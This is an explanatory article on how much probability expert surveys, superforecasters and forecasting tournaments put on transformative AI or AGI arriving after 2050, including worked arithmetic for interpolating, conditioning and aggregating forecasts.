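# How much probability do forecasts put on transformative AI arriving after 2050?

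## What does "after 2050" mean in an AI forecast, and how is the number worked out?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers estimate when it, or a milestone close to it, will arrive by polling specialists, combining the predictions of experienced forecasters, or building models from trends in computing power. People usually quote the result as a single year, the median, by which the forecaster thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived.

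People whose plans run past the middle of the century need to know the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2050. A median doesn't give them this, because someone with a median of 2040 may consider 2055 a real possibility or nearly rule it out. Published forecasts imply probabilities from well under a quarter to well over three quarters. Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but part comes from forecasters answering different questions and from figures that need some arithmetic before readers can compare them.

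### Four milestones

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is roughly defined there as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition lists several ways AI could qualify without matching people at everything. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms the world, or it might do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016 at about the cost of hiring people. Surveillance or autonomous weapons would also count if they drove a large enough change.

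Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does require something like that, at least across most mental work, but there is no agreed test for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The same institute used a very different test for a question about "advanced AI" in its 2022 tournament. Among other things, a single system had to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

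The other two milestones come from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without any human help, could do each task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the milestones would count as reached if machines could do every job but nobody had installed them. HLMI has also had other meanings. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), one group of researchers was asked about HLMI defined as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

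High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are different events, and forecasters give them very different dates. Grace and colleagues found that forecasters put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL by 2116, even though machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

It is also unclear whether AGI or transformative AI should come first. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be mostly easier to reach than AGI. Other forecasters define it by economic growth, which can make it harder to reach. Hadshar describes a survey after the 2022 tournament in which it meant a year when world output exceeds that of the highest earlier year by more than 15%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 13% to AGI by 2070 and 3.8% to growth of that kind.

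Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attribute much of the apparent disagreement to this sort of mismatch. A capability can exist inside one company well before it is widely used, and wide use can come well before any measurable change in the economy. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. The lag for AI may be much shorter, because software spreads faster than wiring. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

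### The curve behind the median

A full forecast is a curve. For each year *t*, write F(*t*) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution. It can rise or stay flat but never fall, because something that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2041. The probability after 2050 is whatever the curve has not yet used up:

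P(after 2050) = 1 − F(2050)

If F(2050) is 70%, the remaining 30% covers arrival between 2051 and 2100 (F(2100) − F(2050)), arrival after 2100, and no arrival at all. A forecaster who confidently expects AGI in the 2060s and another who thinks the whole idea is a mistake can therefore both report 90% after 2050.

Here are two invented forecasts with the same median year.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
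|---|---|---|
| Arrived by end of 2030 | 10% | 25% |
| Arrived by end of 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| Arrived by end of 2050 | 85% | 60% |
| Arrived by end of 2100 | 99% | 80% |
| Ever arrives | 100% | 90% |
| **Probability after 2050** | **15%** | **40%** |

A newspaper would report both forecasts as "2040", their median. Yet B puts well over twice as much probability after 2050 as A does, and a quarter of B's share is the 10% chance that the milestone never comes. B also puts more probability on the next few years, because a less certain forecaster spreads probability in both directions. A median of 2040 guarantees only that no more than 50% of the probability lies after 2050, while a median later than 2050 guarantees that at least 50% does.

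Forecasts tend to be lopsided, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later dates, partly because the milestone can't arrive in the past. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI very soon. Kokotajlo's median for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but at least 10% of the probability still falls after 2050.

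Few sources separate "after 2100" from "never", and a question that stops at 2100 lumps them together. Some methods remove "never" entirely. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, a standard lopsided shape, to each respondent's answers. Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so a respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever come is counted as expecting it very late. This distorts the total probability after 2050 less than it distorts the split between late arrival and "never".

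### When 2050 falls between the published years

Many sources publish only the quartiles, the years by which the forecast probability of arrival reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. Suppose a forecast made in 2025 has quartiles of 2035, 2045 and 2065. The year 2050 lies between the median and the upper quartile, so without any assumptions, F(2050) must be between 50% and 75%. The probability after 2050 is therefore between 25% and 50%.

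To get a single figure, draw a straight line between the two known points. The curve climbs 25 percentage points in the 20 years from 2045 to 2065, and 2050 is five years along:

F(2050) ≈ 50% + 25% × 5/20 = 56.25%

That leaves about 44% after 2050. The straight line probably overstates this a little, because the curve of a forecast with a long right tail is steeper just after the median than it is later on. A lognormal curve, which has such a tail, can pass through all three quartiles, and it leaves 41%. The three-point gap is small compared with the differences between sources, so a straight line is usually accurate enough if the answer is rounded to a whole percent.

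The same problem arises when the survey questions specify the years. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for probabilities 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The year 2050 was 27 years away, so the after-2050 figure for these respondents comes from the fitted curve.

Interpolation fails when 2050 lies outside the quartiles. If the upper quartile is 2042, at most 25% of the probability lies after 2050, and if the lower quartile is 2055, at least 75% does. A more exact figure requires a guess about the shape of the tail, though another published number can sometimes narrow the range. In February 2025, the crowd forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had an upper quartile of 2038 and a 1.7% probability after 2199. Its probability after 2050 was therefore between 1.7% and 25%.

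### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Some forecasts assume that the milestone arrives before a certain date and then ask when. Say a forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and adds that, if it does come by then, there is a 60% chance that it comes by the end of 2050. The 60% applies only inside the 90%, so the unconditional probability is the product:

F(2050) = 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

The probability after 2050 is then 46%, made up of 36% for the rest of the century and 10% for later or never. A reader who overlooked the condition would have said 40%. This mistake always makes late arrival look less likely than the forecaster thinks it is. The Forecasting Research Institute reports its 2026 AGI forecast in this form, with a median year that holds only if AGI arrives before 2100.

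Multiplying works here because a world without AGI before 2100 is also a world without AGI by 2050, so the other 10% adds nothing to the probability of AGI by 2050. It doesn't work for the other common condition, which is that nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question (though not the FAOL one) to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress in AI continue on roughly their present course, but grant that a technical plateau, tight credit, a public backlash or regulation could interrupt it. AI could still arrive by 2050 after a war or a deliberate slowdown, but with a different probability, so the calculation has to include the cases with and without a disruption.

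Take an invented forecast of 70% by 2050 if there is no disruption. Put the chance of a serious disruption at 20%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 in that case at 30%:

F(2050) = 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%

The probability after 2050 rises from 30% to 38%. Sources that exclude disruption rarely publish the two extra numbers, and a reader who supplies them is adding their own forecast, so it is safer to state a range. If the effect of a disruption could be anywhere from none to ruling out arrival by 2050, the probability after 2050 is between 30% and 44%. The lower limit assumes that disruptions never make AI arrive sooner, but one team in the 2022 tournament, quoted by Hadshar, pointed out that a war might do so by starting an arms race.

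### Many people, one number

So far we have considered one forecaster with one curve, but most published figures combine the answers of dozens or thousands of people, commonly by taking the median answer to each question separately. The person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another. This can cause problems even with only three forecasters, as an invented example shows.

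| | By end of 2050 | 2051–2100 | After 2100 or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 70% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Median of each column | 30% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Mean of each column | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% |

Each forecaster is perfectly consistent. The row of medians is nobody's opinion and couldn't be, since 30% of the probability has gone missing.

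A better method is to take the median of the cumulative probabilities at each date instead. The three give 70%, 30% and 20% by 2050, and 80%, 90% and 40% by 2100, so the medians are 30% and 80%. These form a valid cumulative curve, though still not one that any of the three holds. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes this method and shows that it is better calibrated than averaging the probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Both conditions are doubtful here, because people who forecast AI read much of the same material and, as Sarma and colleagues note, have no track record on AGI.

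The probability of arrival after 2050 depends on the method used to combine forecasts. In the table, it is 70% using medians and 60% using means. Averaging dates can give another result. If one forecaster is certain of 2040 and another is certain of 2070, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of arrival after 2050, but averaging their dates gives 2055, and so a 100% chance. The literature review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that averaging dates (more exactly, quantiles) tends to produce a narrower combined forecast, because disagreement between forecasters no longer widens it. Grace and colleagues averaged the probability curves, which preserves that disagreement.

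*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* shows that when judges answer only some of the questions, simple averaging can produce an inconsistent result even if every judge is consistent. In the 2022 tournament, the number of superforecasters who answered the main AGI question varied from 27 to 32, depending on the year it asked about. Because of these gaps, multiplying a group's median chance of arrival before 2100 by its median conditional chance only approximates the median of the individual products.

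Finally, "by 2050" can mean before 2050 begins or before it ends, and many sources don't specify which. "Before 2100" leaves out the year 2100. Hadshar takes "within the next 50 years", in a 2022 survey, to mean by the end of 2072. Here F(2050) always runs to 31 December 2050. In the interpolation example above, the curve rises by 1.25 percentage points a year, so reading "by 2050" as before the year begins would shift the result by about that much.

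## How much probability do AI researchers put after 2050 in surveys?

Several teams have surveyed people who publish AI research since 2012. The answers to the largest survey with published dates, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023, leave about 47% of the probability after 2050 for machines that can do every task and about 81% for machines that can do every job. The same pool of researchers answered both questions within the same few weeks.

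### Four surveys before 2023

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2025; first published in 2016) report a survey of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. They estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. A straight line from 50% in 2040 to 90% in 2075 gives a 61% chance by 2050 and leaves 39% after it. For a group whose median date is 2050, 50% is left after that year.

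In 2016 Grace and colleagues set a higher bar than "most professions" or "a typical human", using the milestones that AI Impacts has used ever since, HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation). They surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences, and about 21% replied. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Linear interpolation between those points puts 62% of the probability after 2050. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of years from the survey date, which allows for the curve's long tail, gives 57%, so "about 60%" is a fair reading. FAOL had a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138, which puts roughly 85% after 2050, though only 97 people answered that question.

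The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* went to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and 524 took part. Its combined forecast reached 50% in 2060, so more than half the probability lay after 2050, though it is hard to be more exact with a single point on the curve. The survey team had also changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data directly with its own.

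For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. The probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50% in 2060 (2059 in the first release), almost the same year as in the survey six years earlier. The interpolated probability of HLMI arriving after 2050 was again about 60%. For full automation of labor (FAOL), no interpolation is needed, because the probability reached 10% in 2050, leaving 90% after that year.

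| Survey | Milestone | Published points | After 2050 | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 | 39–50% | Interpolated |
| 2016 | HLMI | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 | About 60% | Interpolated |
| 2016 | FAOL | 10% by 2036, 50% by 2138 | About 85% | Interpolated |
| 2019 | HLMI, reworded | 50% by 2060 | Over 50% | Lower limit only |
| 2022 | HLMI | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060 | About 60% | Interpolated |
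| 2022 | FAOL | 10% by 2050, 50% by 2164 | 90% | Published point |
| 2023 | HLMI | 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047, 80% by 2110 | About 47% | Interpolated, three years from a published point |
| 2023 | FAOL | 10% by 2037, 20% by 2051 | About 81% | Interpolated, one year from a published point |

### The 2023 survey

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six and tried to contact everyone who had published in them in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found 20,066 email addresses, 18,459 of which worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Respondents could claim $50, and most took about 15 minutes to complete the survey.

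To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions. Some people got the HLMI question, which produced 1,714 usable answers, and others got the FAOL question, which produced 774. Both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw data and gives two more points on the same curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. Because 2050 is only three years after the median, the probability after 2050 can be estimated fairly closely. A straight line from 2047 to 2110 leaves 49% after 2050, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale leaves 47%. Continuing the 2031–2047 slope would leave 44%, but the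 curve flattens after 2047.

About half of that 47% is for arrival after 2100 or never. The rest, about 24 percentage points, is for arrival between 2050 and 2100.

The probability of FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, so it is about 19% at the end of 2050, which leaves 81% for later or never. Adamczewski's version of the curve passes 50% in 2110, six years before the published date, but this difference hardly affects the 2050 figure. His curve doesn't pass 80% until 2843, though that date shouldn't be taken literally. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years, so a good part of the late tail probably comes from people who don't expect full automation at all.

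In the little over a year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the probability researchers put after 2050 fell from about 60% to 47% for HLMI and from 90% to 81% for FAOL. The wider pool of respondents doesn't seem to explain the drop. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences with those who had not, and the two groups' median dates for HLMI were within a few months of each other.

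### How three answers become a curve

Each person in the survey supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. None of the pairs were for 2050, so the analysts estimated the probability for that year from the answers.

They began by throwing out impossible answers. (Over 200 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the years went by.) Then they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and the probability density *t* years after the survey is proportional to

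t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

If F(*t*) is the cumulative curve that results and the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the analysts chose *k* and *θ* to make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

An imaginary respondent who gave the median answer to each HLMI question would put a 10% chance on HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. At 27 years, which is 2050, the curve gives 64%, leaving 36% for after 2050. A straight line between the 20-year and 50-year answers would leave 41%. The five-point difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of method, since the respondent gave no probability for 2050.

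The last step is to average everyone's curves, year by year. If a sceptic's curve is at 10% in 2050, averaging it with the curve of the respondent above gives 37% for that year. The same procedure applies to all 1,714 people, with each person's curve weighted equally.

Adamczewski criticises the gamma fit, with some justice. A curve with two parameters generally can't pass through three points, and the fitting rule tends to match two of them well and the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of AI arriving later or never from 10% to 0.02%. That seriously distorts the respondent's view of the far future. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones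 had little effect on the average.

The choice between median and mean matters much more, especially for FAOL. When AI Impacts asked people for probabilities at set times, the median answers were 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. A straight line between those gives about 4% by 2050, leaving 96% after 2050. The mean answers were 12% and 25%, which leave 85% by the same method. Most people gave very low numbers and a minority gave high ones, so the mean is well above the typical answer.

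This wide spread is easy to miss in the published graphs because the shaded band around the curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and with so many respondents that band is narrow. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the top 15% of answers were 75% or higher, which leaves at most 25% for after 2050. When it asked about 40 years, the bottom 15% of answers were 10% or lower, which puts at least 90% after 2050. The 47% figure therefore averages widely differing forecasts. The split is sharper for FAOL. Adamczewski found that by 2080 the fitted curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

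### Naming the year or naming the probability

AI Impacts put its timing questions in two ways and assigned people to them at random. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities: in how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI? The other half got fixed years: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (The longest interval was 50 years for the other milestones. The 40 was a slip in an early survey, and AI Impacts kept it for consistency.)

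Grace and colleagues found that the group given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while the group given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. A person with a settled forecast would describe the same curve either way. Asking about fixed years had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

Respondents who were given fixed years put the mean probability of HLMI at 35% within 20 years and 55% within 40. Linear interpolation gives 42% by 2050, which leaves 58% after 2050. The overall figure of 47% after 2050 is an average of two groups of almost equal size, so respondents who were given fixed probabilities must have left about 36%. The change in question format, which should make no difference, therefore moves the answer by about 22 percentage points, more than the shift between 2022 and 2023.

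The problem also affects nearer, more concrete milestones. Adamczewski points out that for the job of retail salesperson, the median answer among people who were given years and asked for probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043. Among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by then or sooner.

Nobody has shown which format comes closer to what researchers really believe, or whether they have a definite belief at all, so mixing the two equally is a reasonable compromise. The difference between formats also makes surveys harder to compare over time. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities and got 39%, close to the 36% from the same format ten years later. The apparent jump to 60% between their survey and the one in 2016 may be due much more to the new format and the stricter definition than to researchers growing more sceptical.

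### Every task, but not every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still. In the three AI Impacts surveys, the forecast dates for a 50% chance of each were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

In the survey, full automation of labor (FAOL) has a 19% chance of arriving by 2050, compared with 53% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). These estimates look incoherent because a job seems to be either one complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so FAOL should be at least as likely by 2050 as HLMI.

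Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But respondents got one question or the other at random, and the groups were large, so the groups can't have differed much in their views about AI. The difference in their answers must come from the questions.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap, but they mention two possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. This can't explain much of the gap. Even if such a disruption would certainly prevent arrival by 2050, respondents would have to give it a probability of about 64% to lower the figure from 53% to 19%. If AI could sometimes arrive despite a disruption, that probability would have to be even higher.

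The other explanation seems more promising. Before answering the FAOL question, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI group didn't get these questions first, and may have pictured a generally capable machine without considering whether it could do surgery or management. If so, the FAOL answers are more carefully considered, although thinking about the hardest jobs first could also make people too pessimistic.

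People may also interpret the words differently. "Full automation of labor" suggests a world in which nobody works, which would take far longer to reach than building the machines. The instruction to ignore adoption is easy to overlook. Even Sarma and colleagues, in a careful review of AGI forecasts, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered their critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The *FAQ* doesn't discuss the gap between HLMI and FAOL by name, but the first serious limitation it lists is inconsistency between framings. Grace replies that such sensitivity is not uncommon, and that AI Impacts words its questions in several ways to check for it and limit its effect, and draws attention to it when reporting the results. Grace adds that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future, and that the guesses of many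 fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is making the decision. On this view, the forecasts are rough estimates and nobody should act on the exact numbers.

That is a good defence of running the survey, but a weaker defence of quoting only one number from it, as people usually do. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six of them gave a date only for HLMI, and one gave dates for both. Readers of this literature therefore mostly see the HLMI forecast, which leaves 47% after 2050, and rarely the FAOL forecast, which leaves 81%.

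Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. Averaging the two published curves would leave 64% after 2050. Adamczewski also prefers the median curve to the mean, though with very low confidence that this is an improvement. The resulting forecast gives 20% by 2048 and 50% by 2073, which leaves about 78% after 2050. The same answers can therefore support 47%, 64%, 78% or 81%, depending on which questions the analyst includes and how the analyst combines them.

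One piece of evidence in the survey favours the earlier dates. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years to reach human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents also thought that progress had sped up, which would shorten the estimate further. But this is weak evidence, because half of the areas reaching human level is a much weaker condition than machines doing everything, and people who work on speech recognition aren't measuring progress towards robot surgeons.

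Neither milestone exactly matches transformative AI. A few occupations that are hard to automate could delay FAOL for decades after AI had transformed the economy. This is a reason to think that 81% is too high an estimate for transformative AI, and perhaps that 47% is too. But real change in the world lags behind feasibility, which is a reason to think the estimates are too low.

### If science is disrupted

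The instruction about disruption also means that 47% is a conditional figure. AI Impacts attached the same condition to the 2022 forecast.

The respondents didn't estimate the chance of a disruption, but it could add only a limited amount to the 47%. Without a disruption, the probability of HLMI by 2050 is 53%. At worst, a disruption would reduce that to zero, so every 10 percentage points of disruption risk add at most about 5 points to the probability after 2050. A 10% risk would raise the 47% to at most 52%, and a 20% risk would raise it to at most 58%. It is unclear whether a deliberate slowdown of AI by governments would count as a "major negative disruption" to science. Respondents who thought it wouldn't may have already included the possibility of a slowdown in their estimates.

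The FAOL figure needs no such correction, because respondents were free to take disruptions into account.

### Who answers

Since 85% of the people with working addresses didn't take part, critics of the survey have wondered whether those who did are typical. They usually suspect that people who worry about AI are more willing to respond, and such people may also expect advanced AI sooner.

AI Impacts tried to limit selection bias in its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered everyone payment after a small trial showed that this raised the response rate. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few sceptics can have dropped out partway. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts can't have made up much of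 the sample. In AI Impacts' reply to critics, Grace notes that a similarly large survey of AI researchers by another team had a response rate of 4%.

The team also used public information to compare samples of people who did and didn't respond. People working in industry, women and highly cited researchers were all under-represented. Neither citation counts nor time in the field made a significant difference to forecasts of HLMI. But people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one critics suspect, and correcting for it would bring the overall date forward by less than a year and lower the probability after 2050 by about a percentage point.

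These checks cover only traits that can be looked up. They can't detect a difference in opinion between two researchers of the same age, country and employer, only one of whom responded. Most of Grace's reply also concerns the survey's questions about human extinction. Its strongest check is that people who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else, which doesn't show whether they would have given the same dates. Still, a bias in who responds would have to be very large to match the 22-point difference between giving respondents a year and giving them a probability, or the 34-point difference between asking about tasks and asking about jobs.

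Expertise in AI is also different from expertise in forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They note that specialists have often done badly at predicting developments in their own fields.

### Three years on

The 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and a year later Grace, replying to critics, described its results as "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, but its main finding is about policy, with more than half favouring slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Newer forecasts of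 arrival dates come from other kinds of respondents, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

The 2023 curve needs adjusting for the time that has passed, even if no researcher has changed their mind. It gave HLMI about a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and that hasn't happened. Removing those years and scaling up the remaining probability raises the probability after 2050 from 47% to 52%. What researchers have learned about AI since 2023 could easily outweigh this increase. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the probability they put after 2050 fell by about 13 points, and another fall half that size would more than cancel the increase.

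## How much did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put after 2050?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts debate the future for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). By comparison, most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey finished in about 15 minutes and never had to defend their answers. On the tournament's question about AGI, the superforecasters left about 80% of the probability after 2050 and the experts left about 55%. Their answers to other questions about AI leave anywhere from about 40% to more than 95% after 2050.

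### Four months of argument

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Many of the experts specialised in dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war or pandemics, so "all experts" below is a much broader group than "AI experts".

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing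 more than five million words in total, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose contributions their teammates voted most useful. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 in time to pay a prize for it, so for dates after 2030 participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored higher the closer they came. The idea behind this method, called reciprocal scoring, is that if you expect the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the right answer yourself.

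There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. In an experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*), forecasters scored this way were as accurate as forecasters scored on what actually happened. But Karger and colleagues concede that a forecaster who expects the others to be biased has a reason to copy the bias. Hadshar reports that superforecasters got higher scores than experts in the tournament only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their high scores may reflect how well they know one another more than how well they predict events.

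Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a fair sample of their kind. According to readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also report that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were just wrong about the risks. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

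### When will Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists?

For its main AGI question, the institute relied on one person's judgement instead of a list of tests. It asked how likely Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, was to affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Because 2050 is one of the dates, a single subtraction gives the probability after 2050.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
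|---|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| By 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| **After 2050** | **79.5%** | **54.5%** | **54%** |
| of which after 2100 or never | 25.2% | 15% | 13% |

Every group put more than two-thirds of its post-2050 probability between 2051 and 2100. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by contrast, respondents put about half of their post-2050 probability for HLMI after 2100. The superforecasters mostly expected Bostrom to recognise AGI by 2100, but not by 2050.

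Few people answered this question, probably because the organisers gave each person a random selection of the tournament's 45 shorter-run questions. Only five AI experts answered, so their median is just the middle person's answer. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled, which one or two people changing their minds could easily cause, while that of the superforecasters' answers fell by 42%.

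Even so, individual views ranged widely. One team's written summary defends forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, which leave nothing after 2050. Another defends forecasts of nearly 0% by 2030 and 15–40% by 2050, which leave 60–85% after 2050. Debate doesn't seem to have brought the two sides closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views on the main dangers the tournament covered.

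The superforecasters evidently treated the question as one about AGI and not about Bostrom's public statements, since they gave a 75% chance by 2100, when Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would be well over 100. Bostrom's standard for AGI still matters, though, and participants had to guess it. The question has one advantage over AI Impacts' HLMI question, which required respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Tournament participants could count wars, disasters and deliberate slowdowns, and their written arguments show that they did, so the 80% needs no correction for these.

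### Four tests for "advanced AI"

The institute also asked when a single AI system, publicly known, would meet four criteria:

1. It reliably gets through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.
2. It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
3. It does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.
4. It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

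Participants gave the years by which they put the chance at 5%, 50% and 95%. The superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120, from 32–34 people. The medians for all experts were 2029, 2046 and 2097, from 23–24 people. The medians for the nine AI experts were 2029, 2046 and 2100.

For the superforecasters, 2050 lies between the 5% and 50% points, so the probability after 2050 must be between 50% and 95%. A straight line puts it at 68%:

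F(2050) ≈ 5% + 45% × 15/25 = 32%

A lognormal curve through the 5% and 50% points gives nearly the same answer. For the experts, 2050 comes four years after the median, but the next known point is about half a century away, so the choice of curve affects the answer more. A straight line puts about 46% of the probability after 2050, and a lognormal curve puts about 41% there. The AI experts' figures are within a percentage point of these.

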